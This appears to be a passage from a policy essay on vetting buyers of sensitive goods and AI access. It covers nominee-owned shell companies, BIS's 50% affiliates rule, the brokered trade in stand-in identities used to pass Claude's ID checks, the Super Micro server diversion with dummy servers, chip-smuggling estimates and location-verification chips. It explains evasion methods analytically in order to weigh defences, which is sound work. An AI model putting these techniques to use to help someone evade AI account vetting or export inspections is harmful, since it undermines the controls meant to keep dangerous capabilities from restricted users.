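Checking the identities on a register would remove false names such as Jesus Christ, but not nominees such as Lu Zhang, who can prove who they are. Detecting a nominee requires finding out whether he paid for his shares, who receives the profits and whose instructions he follows. No government could do that for every company, but it might do it for a small sample, or for companies that buy sensitive goods.

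The exemption covers any company formed under American law, even if all its owners live abroad. A foreign launderer can therefore avoid the reporting duty by forming the company in Wyoming, where the experiment found firms especially willing to sell without asking for identification. Findley and colleagues doubted in 2012 that registers would work and preferred to make formation firms collect ownership information. The exemption would be easier to defend if the United States had taken their advice. Without a register or licensed formation firms, the bank may be the first institution to ask who owns the company, and it normally accepts the customer's answer.

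### The 50% rule for listed companies

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a listing to the company and its branches, but not to its legally separate subsidiaries unless they were listed too. BIS complained in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that listed firms could keep creating new companies, and that it had to publish another rule each time.

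The new rule automatically restricted any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, including those on a separate list of military end users. BIS added the listed parties' stakes together and traced them through layers of companies. In its example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, a total of 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. Because BIS treated restricted companies as if they were listed themselves, the restrictions also apply to company D if C owns half of it. Banks multiply the percentages to find beneficial owners, which would give A and B only 25% of D between them. BIS modelled the rule on the Treasury's sanctions rules, which American banks must already follow.

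The 50% rule also required exporters to find out who owned a customer, whereas BIS normally lets them believe what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag. Exporters could be liable for a mistake even if they had acted in good faith. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but couldn't tell how much, it had to find out or get a licence unless an exception applied. A large minority stake or a shared board member was also a red flag.

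This would create a lot of work for honest exporters. The government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company, and in some countries ownership records are poor or secret. BIS expected the change to the Entity List to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year, but that figure doesn't include the time exporters would spend investigating customers who turned out to be harmless.

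Selat might still escape the rule. The rule would apply if the listed factory owned Selat. But if the factory's owner held Selat's shares in his own name, and BIS hadn't listed him personally, no listed party would own any of it. The rule follows ownership down from a listed company to its subsidiaries, so it misses a sister company with the same owner. A listed company could also keep its stake at 49%, or buy through an American subsidiary. Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule* notes that the rule did not cover US companies owned by listed parties.

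BIS can also catch new names by listing addresses. Some belong to secretarial firms, whose offices serve as the official address of many companies. If Selat used one of these addresses, the exporter would have a reason to stop even though it had never heard of Selat.

The 50% rule was in force for six weeks. The Treasury Secretary announced in a television interview on 30 October 2025 that the government would suspend it, although the rule belonged to a different department (ArentFox Schiff, *Was It a Bird?*, 2025). The suspension, which began on 10 November, was part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

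The suspension was due to end a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued it until 10 January 2027. On the same day, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

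Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* explains that the old standard applies again for now. As of December 2026, a listed company's legally separate subsidiary is not restricted merely because of its owner. An exporter that knows the goods are really for the parent still can't sell to the subsidiary. The 50% rule will return in January unless the government extends the suspension again.

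### What an AI company can see of a customer's owners

Anthropic's bar on companies more than 50% owned from unsupported regions closes much the same gap as BIS's rule. A company exactly half owned by a Chinese firm on the Entity List would pass Anthropic's test but would fall under BIS's rule if that rule were in force. The trade deal suspended BIS's rule but not Anthropic's bar, which is part of Anthropic's own terms of service. Anthropic's written policy on subsidiaries is therefore currently stricter than the government's policy on subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List.

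Enforcing the policy is harder because Anthropic's instructions to organisations applying for its cybersecurity tiers mention a registration number but not owners. If the applicant is a Delaware company, the number leads to a state record that doesn't name the owners, and there is no federal register to consult. Anthropic may find a well-known Chinese parent company by searching the news, but it has little chance of finding an owner who has paid a nominee to stand in for them.

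An AI company could at least ask organisations to name their owners on a form, as banks do. This would cost little, catch applicants who had never thought about the restriction, and make a false answer a clear breach of contract. It wouldn't stop the owner of Selat, because the owner's accountant would sign the form.

The government already expects some technology suppliers to check who ultimately owns their customers. Under the November 2026 rule on remote computing, certain advanced chips need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this includes a company based elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The test doesn't require calculating ownership percentages, but it works only if the data centre can identify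 the parent. If a nominee appears to own the customer, the data centre may conclude that the customer has no parent.

Hidden ownership will therefore recur with AI, and it will be harder to detect. Selat has to give the Ohio exporter a delivery address, and it may have to explain why it doesn't want the grinder installed. Such details expose many false buyers, but a customer for an AI model needn't supply any of them. If the AI company closes Selat's account, the owner can register another company for a few hundred dollars and apply again without moving any machines.

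However, a criminal can't shop around for an AI company as easily as for a formation firm. The experiment included 3,773 formation firms, and a firm that refused a customer had no way to warn the next one. Only a few companies sell access to the most capable models, so a rejected customer soon has to return to one that has already vetted him.

A rejected applicant can reapply under new names. If a careless AI company approved 5% of shell companies and judged each application separately, someone who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. But the AI company would receive all 20 applications and could compare them. If several shared an address, director, payment card or computer, one rejection could expose the rest. The owner would then need a different stand-in and card for each application, which costs far more than registering a company.

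### Known institutions only

An AI company could avoid most of this trouble by giving its most dangerous capabilities only to institutions it already knows. A criminal who can buy a registration number in a day still can't buy a hospital's patients or a university's forty years of publications. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to only a small group of partners, so its staff could look into each one individually.

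Its Red Team Access tier is larger and relies on evidence of real work, such as professional accreditation, which a shell company would struggle to get. Part of the route for smaller firms is easier to fake. One requirement is a business registration at least a year old, and some formation firms sell "shelf" companies, which they registered years earlier and kept unused to sell later. But the applicant must also meet other requirements, such as having two certified testers.

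An AI company can know an institution without knowing who controls it. A respectable security firm may gain a new investor after approval and keep the same name, staff and website. OpenAI requires organisations to report material changes, which should include a change of owner, but it relies on them to do so. Asking about ownership every year would help with honest firms, and checking news about mergers and investments would catch some of the others.

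A small tier is also unfair to newcomers. A two-person security firm in Nairobi may do excellent work but be unknown to an AI company in San Francisco. Excluding it from a tier for attacks on power grids does little harm, because few firms have a legitimate reason to do that work. The harm is much greater for ordinary defensive work, since many of the people who find and repair software flaws work alone or in little-known firms.

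## Forged and borrowed identities

Selat's owner hid behind a company and an accountant, but a user can also hide his identity with a single passport. Anthropic doesn't offer its model, Claude, in Russia. A programmer in Moscow who wants to use it could forge papers for an invented person, use a stranger's stolen passport, or pay someone from a permitted country to pass the identity check with their own papers and give him the account.

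Banks have encountered both forged and borrowed identities. They call an invented customer a *synthetic identity*, which often combines made-up details with a real one, such as a child's Social Security number. A *money mule* is a person who lets a criminal use their bank account. *Following the Fraud*, a paper from the British think tank RUSI, describes a common kind of scam in which the victim pays into an account that a mule operates but the fraudster controls.

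### What a passport and a selfie can catch

A document check tests whether a government issued the document, and a live selfie tests whether the person in front of the camera is the one the document describes.

| Whose identity it is | Document check | Live selfie |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person's | Catches a poor forgery | Little help if the forger used his own photo |
| A theft victim's | Passes if the document is genuine | Catches a thief who can't imitate the victim's face |
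| A willing stand-in's | Passes | Passes |

The stand-in passes because, like Selat's accountant, he really is the person in the passport.

Statistics on fake selfies also miss stand-ins, because their selfies are real. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Persona, Anthropic's contractor, analysed more than 27 million selfies that companies in various industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. In 86.2% of cases, somebody had shown the camera a fake image or another imitation. No AI-made image was involved in 76.5% of attempts, so cruder tricks are still more common among the fakes that companies catch. The figures can't include deepfakes good enough to pass.

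Reports differ on how good AI forgeries are. Qian writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that AI services can already make fake IDs that pass the checks on major platforms. Antipov reports that users of Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of the forgeries and fear that the forgery sites keep their photographs. Buyers who distrust the forgeries have a reason to pay to use a real person's identity instead.

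### Mules and invented customers at banks

FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports filed in 2021, or 42%, related to identity. These reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. They record suspicions, not proven crimes, and include break-ins to existing accounts as well as new accounts opened under false names.

British figures are more recent. Cifas is a not-for-profit fraud prevention service whose members, including banks, retailers and telecoms firms, share their cases. The table combines Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) with its half-year update, Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026):

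| Cases recorded | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | Over 444,000 | Over 220,000 |
| Identity fraud | Over 242,000 | Nearly 130,000 |
| Takeover of an existing account | Over 78,000 | Nearly 40,000 |
| Money mules | Over 22,000 | Over 13,000 |

Cifas says mule cases rose 69% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. That implies only about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, which leaves more than 14,000 for the second half. If Cifas counted mules the same way throughout, the number then fell slightly in the first half of 2026. The most likely explanation for the jump is that Cifas introduced a new category for mule cases during 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* also attributes part of the rise to this category and to better detection.

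The table shows about ten identity frauds for every mule, but this may overstate how much more often criminals use stolen names, because mules are less likely to be reported. Someone whose identity has been stolen may receive a bill for a loan they never took out and complain, while a mule has agreed to the arrangement and has good reason to keep quiet.

Synthetic identities are even harder to count, because there may be no victim to complain. Cifas reports growing concern about them, but its headline figures don't separate them from stolen identities. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* puts US losses on unsecured credit at $2.94 billion in 2025, up about 10% a year from $1.8 billion in 2020. The estimate is from research by Datos Insights and Mitek Systems, which sells identity checks and so benefits if banks are worried about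 fraud.

Recruiting money mules is an organised business. In 2023, a police operation across 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and led to 1,013 arrests, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. Cifas found that 57% of British mules in the first half of 2026 were under 30, and that recruiters attract them with fake jobs and "business opportunities".

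### The trade in verified Claude accounts

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents (Meduza, *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification*, 2026). By late November, brokers in Russia were offering to get accounts through the check for 4,000 to 5,000 rubles. Antipov's *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (2026) reports that the brokers recruited migrants at building sites and other workplaces. The migrants came from Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where Claude is available.

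The price comes from a single source. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) credits the story to Baza, a Telegram channel. The article says the migrants received a small reward but doesn't give the amount, and nobody has reported how many people bought the service.

There is better evidence that such a trade exists. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, had already described agents travelling to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people for identity checks. Her account relies on informal conversations and desk research, but she also cites an earlier case in which dealers sold iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, used such scans to confirm that each user was a different human being. *WIRED*'s *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation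 Restrictions* separately reported that sellers openly offered Claude accounts on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram.

According to Antipov, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found accounts registered to Indonesians on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the subscription. A story about a Chinese trader riding 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle to recruit Indonesian villagers comes from a viral post that nobody has confirmed.

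The total size of the trade is unknown. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers it later judged to have broken its rules, according to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans that cites Anthropic's share prospectus. Both figures cover every kind of violation, and many of the banned accounts may never have faced an ID check. But the revenue, perhaps $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion, shows that some violators kept their access long enough to spend a lot of money.

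The trade can also harm the stand-ins. Qian warns that criminals could reuse a stand-in's face to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the stand-in might be blamed. A builder who accepts a small reward for five minutes in front of a phone probably doesn't know about this risk.

### What an identity costs and what it is worth

The Russian price is about $50 to $63, assuming 80 rubles to the dollar. The cheapest Indonesian accounts also cost about $50, at 7 yuan to the dollar. A reasonable working figure is $60 per identity.

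The buyer can still lose the account. The migrant's passport doesn't make the programmer in Moscow eligible, because Anthropic's rules also exclude people who are physically in Russia. Anthropic can ban him for his location even if it never discovers the stand-in, and the sellers of the Indonesian accounts offered no guarantee against bans.

Nobody has published the average life of a bought account. 袁 mentions one user in China who lasted more than a year and another whose new account lasted a minute. The cost of staying connected depends heavily on where the average lies:

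| Average life of an account | Identities needed per month | Monthly cost at $60 each |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 30 | $1,800 |
| One week | 4.3 | About $260 |
| One month | 1 | $60 |
| One year | 0.08 | $5 |

The table leaves out subscription fees, which a banned user may also lose.

A keen programmer might pay $200 a month for Anthropic's Max subscription. Buying an identity adds only $5 a month if the account lasts a year. But if accounts last a week, replacing identities costs more than the subscription, and most people would give up, use another model or turn to a service that pools accounts.

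A criminal group can afford much more. Eurojust (2025), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, described a gang that made at least €3 million, mainly by sending fake business emails, and recruited hundreds of mules to launder the money. If access to a strong model raised the gang's profit by only 1%, the extra €30,000 would pay for about 500 identities. A gang that already recruits mules would also know where to find stand-ins. Criminals do try to use Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse.

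Even $1,800 a month is less than a state would pay one skilled engineer. A state can also issue a genuine passport to a person it has invented, and no forgery check will detect this.

The price of a stand-in is therefore more likely to deter a harmless programmer than a hostile state. It is a bigger obstacle for anyone who needs many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. This was before Anthropic introduced the ID check in April. At $60 each, 24,000 verified identities would have cost about $1.4 million, which a large AI developer could pay. Finding that many stand-ins would be harder, because it would take more than 1,000 recruiters at the European police operation's ratio of 23 stand-ins per recruiter. But if the vetter doesn't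 notice when one face verifies many accounts, a handful of stand-ins would be enough.

### Repeat checks

ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues alert on identifying deepfakes targeting financial institutions* (2024) reports that FinCEN's analysis suggested banks often discover AI-made identity documents when they review account-opening papers again. In September 2026, Persona introduced a service that similarly re-examines suspicious checks after they have finished. Antipov notes that outsiders don't know whether Anthropic uses the service or how well the service detects stand-ins.

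The vetter has to repeat the identity check to catch a stand-in. An honest user can take another selfie in a minute, but the programmer in Moscow has to find the same builder again. The account will survive an average of one repeat check if the broker can produce the builder half the time, and nine if the broker can produce him nine times in ten. Surprise checks with short deadlines would work best, and an AI company could save them for accounts that ask for something dangerous. Some honest customers would miss the deadline too, so a failed check should suspend the account until the customer responds, rather than close it permanently.

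### Tying the account to a device or a job

If an account works only on one device, a seller can't give the same login to ten buyers. Tying accounts to devices does much less against a stand-in who verifies one account for one buyer, because the buyer can register his own device or take over the stand-in's. Tying an account to a phone number is particularly weak, because a criminal can move a victim's number to another SIM card. Cifas recorded a 402% rise in these unauthorised SIM swaps from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

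An employer can also hold the account and give access only to named staff. But some employees sell their logins too. In Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026), 13% of respondents said that in the past year they had sold a company login to a former colleague or knew someone who had. That title and Infosecurity Magazine's *One in Eight Workers Has Sold Their Corporate Logins* both overstate the finding, because the 13% includes people who only knew a seller, and many people may know about the same sale. If ten colleagues knew about each seller, only about 1.2% of staff would be sellers.

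If an organisation filled all 75 places in Anthropic's Red Team Access and each user had a 1.2% chance of selling a login during the year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 60%. Security professionals may be more careful than the 2,000 employees in the survey, who all worked for large British firms. But 43% of the top executives surveyed called selling logins justifiable, compared with 13% of all respondents.

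### Vouching for named people

Feldman and colleagues propose that research institutions confirm who their users are. Colleges already do something similar when they enrol students who receive federal aid, and criminals have exploited the process. Orrick's *FinCEN alerts financial institutions of fraud schemes targeting federal student aid programs* (2026) describes fraud rings that enrol "ghost students", using stolen or false identities, and "straw students", who are real people knowingly taking part in the scheme. Some of the fraudsters allegedly used AI to invent identities and do the coursework.

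A college may have thousands of students whom no member of staff knows personally, so an invented student could go unnoticed, but a laboratory head who works with the same researchers every day would spot an invented one. An AI company should therefore ask for a named supervisor who has met the user, instead of accepting any university email address. This would exclude most invented people, but a real researcher could still lend out an account.

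That researcher would probably charge far more than a builder, who has no use for Claude and loses nothing when Anthropic bans the account in his name. A virologist who lends out access could lose a job, a career and the use of Claude, and might get the whole laboratory banned. A virologist might still do it for a friend or under threat, but a broker is unlikely to find one who will do it for 5,000 rubles.

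## Diversion after approval

A seller can correctly identify a customer and still lose control of the product after the sale. Suppose the Malaysian aircraft-parts factory is genuine and its owner honestly wants the jig grinder to make aircraft parts, so the Ohio company rightly approves the order. Two years later, a dealer offers the factory double what it paid, the factory sells, and the grinder ends up in Russia. A better identity check wouldn't have helped, because nobody used a false name.

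Other buyers already plan to pass the goods on when they order them. They may have a real office and years of honest trade behind them, which is why a smuggler would want their help. In both cases the vetter approves the sale based on what it knows at the time, and the diversion happens afterwards.

### Through a third country

Goods bound for a forbidden destination usually stop somewhere permitted first. Moving cargo through an intermediate country is called *transshipment*, and most of it is innocent. A container going from Ohio to Jakarta may well change ships in Singapore. Transshipment becomes a means of diversion when the paperwork lists the stop as the final destination.

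Russia has obtained American computer chips this way since the United States tightened its export controls in 2022. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on export data from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, four American chipmakers whose products investigators had repeatedly found in Russian weapons. The staff asked for figures on exports to Russia and to ten other places with firms that might be helping it, including Armenia, Kazakhstan, Turkey and Hong Kong. Some of these places had imported far more American chips in 2022 and 2023 than before. BIS had made few end-use checks there, which the staff blamed largely on a lack of money.

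The chips in the weapons and the trade figures are together hard to explain without diversion, but neither would prove it on its own. Russia could have bought a chip legally in 2021 and put it in a missile in 2023, and Kazakhstan's imports could have risen because its own factories were busy. Even together, the two kinds of evidence don't show what share of the extra chips went to Russia.

Ordinary chips are also very hard to trace, because many cost a few dollars and pass through several distributors before anyone solders them into a product. Smugglers have even diverted AI servers, which should be much easier to trace because they can cost $250,000, carry serial numbers and are useful only in buildings with a great deal of electricity.

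### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account comes from the prosecutors. Sun has since pleaded guilty, and Liaw denies the charges.

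According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required export licence.

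Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. One auditor was away enjoying himself at Company-1's expense when he should have been inspecting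 a site, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

For the audit in August 2025, the defendants filled a rented warehouse with thousands of nonworking replicas of the servers. They reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department inspected in December. Before that inspection, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moved them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun also lied to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the description of the indictment in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

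| Check | What it relied on | How the defendants allegedly faked it |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's approval of each order | Documents naming Company-1 as the end user | False documents and messages |
| Super Micro's questions about capacity | Leases for data-centre space | False leases |
| Super Micro's audit, August 2025 | The sight of servers in a warehouse | Dummy servers and a friendly auditor |
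| Commerce's inspection, December 2025 | Servers, boxes and serial numbers in a warehouse | Dummies with transferred labels, and false statements |

A customer could pass all four checks without a single working server in the warehouse. A serial number identifies a machine only if the sticker is still on the original machine. An inspector could have learned more by choosing ten boxes at random and asking someone to plug in the contents. Even if only one box in ten had held a dummy, testing ten would have given the inspector about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and in this warehouse the first box would probably have held one.

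The quantity of hardware could also be checked against electricity use. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. If each chip and its share of the server draws 1.25 kilowatts, the chips need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. The local electricity company would know whether Company-1 was using that much power, even if it had forged a lease. A customer that leaves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing computers unused in boxes should have to explain why.

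Better inspections would still have come too late to stop the $510 million shipment, which had left for China about three months before the audit and about seven months before Commerce's visit. By then an inspector could stop the next order but couldn't bring any servers back. The Justice Department describes the dummies as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether the officer believed what he saw.

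An earlier review also found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to evade export controls or knew that products might be diverted. A board member conducted it after the company's accounting firm resigned in 2024, examining 11 export transactions. That is a small sample for a company of that size, and a reviewer who relied on the paperwork would have been reading documents that the defendants had allegedly written.

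Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls and to obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. A judge moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that somebody diverted the servers, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew.

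Super Micro is not a defendant and presents itself as a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an internal investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. But a grand jury has subpoenaed the company for information on its compliance programme and internal controls as well as on Liaw, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026).

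### How many chips reach China

Prosecutors give only a minimum figure for the servers that Company-1 diverted, even after a long investigation with bank records and video. Estimating the total that all smugglers have moved is much harder.

In an influential June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests*, 2025). Their central estimate was about 140,000.

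CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States restricts. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards averaged about 400, which implied a total of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The total could be too high, because two sellers might advertise the same stock and a broker might list chips that he only hopes to obtain. But the listings could also miss smugglers who have one large customer and no need to advertise.

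Later estimates give computing power as well as the number of chips, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

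The three estimates are not fully independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's estimate, from April 2026, is the best of the three because it calculates the total in two ways.

One way to estimate the number of smuggled chips starts with the sellers in China. News reports suggest that between 38 and 150 dealers were active in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. At middling values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, dealers sold 120,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, so the total number smuggled would be about 146,000. This is a simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation, which it ran many times with different values to get a range.

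The other approach starts with the chips that have gone missing outside China. Epoch AI listed every case it could find in indictments and news reports, from a college student with six chips to Super Micro. The cases totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

The second adjustment matters far more than the first. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really did reach China. The total then depends on how much smuggling comes to light:

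| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

That is nearly the whole range Epoch AI reports for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its central assumption is a 25% detection rate, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured whether chip smugglers are easier or harder to catch than tax cheats.

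Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up 89% of the allegations. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them are. McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt (2026) report in *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in connection with Megaspeed, though a source said that Nvidia was not the target.

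Epoch AI averaged the two methods' estimates, which narrowed the range. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone. The narrower range would be reasonable if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but both depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find, so the true range is probably wider.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on diversion. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs, since China doesn't forbid the sale of these chips. At Super Micro's average price per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Countries' trade records often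 disagree for other reasons, such as counting goods by where they were made instead of where they were last shipped from, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

The shipments that researchers can document individually are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The group considers this total almost certainly too low because it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips named in them.

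Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, so smugglers may have brought in more than legal importers did. Smuggling may since have slowed, as several large networks have been exposed. Buyers also have less reason to smuggle some older AI chips, because the US government began to consider licences for them case by case in January 2026. But prosecutors were still finding big cases that autumn, when they charged a Californian man with sending $300 million of servers to China. In December senators were still pressing Nvidia's chief executive for a figure on smuggling (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

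These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use without importing them, such as the chips outside China that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) says that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Much of this remote use was legal until BIS issued its new rule in November 2026.

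### Chips that report their location

A dummy server can fool an inspector because the inspector sees only the outside of the box. Several researchers and members of Congress would prefer to check the chip itself. In the most discussed design, each chip holds a secret key that its owner can't easily read. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer times the reply.

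The timing limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If *t* is the time in milliseconds between question and answer, the signal has gone there and back, so the distance in kilometres is at most:

300 × *t* / 2

Suppose the trusted computer is in Singapore and Company-1 claims to keep its servers in Malaysia. A reply within 4 milliseconds would mean the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the southernmost province of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive any sooner, so a quick reply shows that the chip is not in China. A slow reply might only mean that the network is busy.

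This would have caused Company-1 serious trouble. A dummy server can't respond because it has no key, but a real server still in its box can't respond either, so the rule would have to set a deadline for switching chips on. If servers had to respond within 30 days of delivery, the missing responses from those that disappeared in early May 2025 would have triggered an alert in June, six months before Commerce's inspection.

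Congress has considered making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required exporters to build location verification into advanced chips. At the end of October 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) still described location checks as an option that policymakers increasingly favoured, which suggests that they were not yet a general legal duty. The article introduces a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of what the checks can and can't do for enforcement.

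One objection is that someone might extract a chip's key and put it in a small device in Malaysia, which would answer checks on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. Extracting the key would take skill and might destroy some chips, so smuggling would cost more even if the method sometimes worked. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet, but it would then miss its checks, and someone would have to find out why.

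Staff would have to investigate why chips missed their checks. If a million chips were abroad and 1% missed a monthly check because of repairs or network faults, there would be 10,000 alarms a month. Many would come from the same few buildings, which would reduce the work, but BIS completed only 1,840 end-use checks in all of fiscal 2025. BIS is slow to follow up on the checks it already makes, which suggests it would struggle with a system that generated many more leads.

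A stricter version would disable any chip that missed its checks. That would solve much of the staffing problem, but it would also let someone switch off other people's data centres. Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any such switch. Foreign customers might also prefer a supplier that can't turn off their hardware. A chip that only reports its location avoids most of this objection, so it is the better place to start.

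Location checks can't detect a Chinese company running its programs on a chip in Malaysia, because the chip really is in Malaysia. Better engineering can't remove this limitation. If location checks make smuggling harder, more customers will rent chips abroad instead.

### Goods, access and outputs

If Company-1 had bought access to a hosted AI model instead of servers, it would have had no hardware to repack in unmarked boxes and no need to fill a warehouse with dummies. It could still have let customers in China use its account, as the section on resellers describes. The AI company could have closed the account once it noticed, but those customers would have kept the answers they already had.

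Diversion can therefore involve four quite different things:

| What the customer passes on | Can the supplier stop its use? | Can the recipient copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| A server | Rarely | No |
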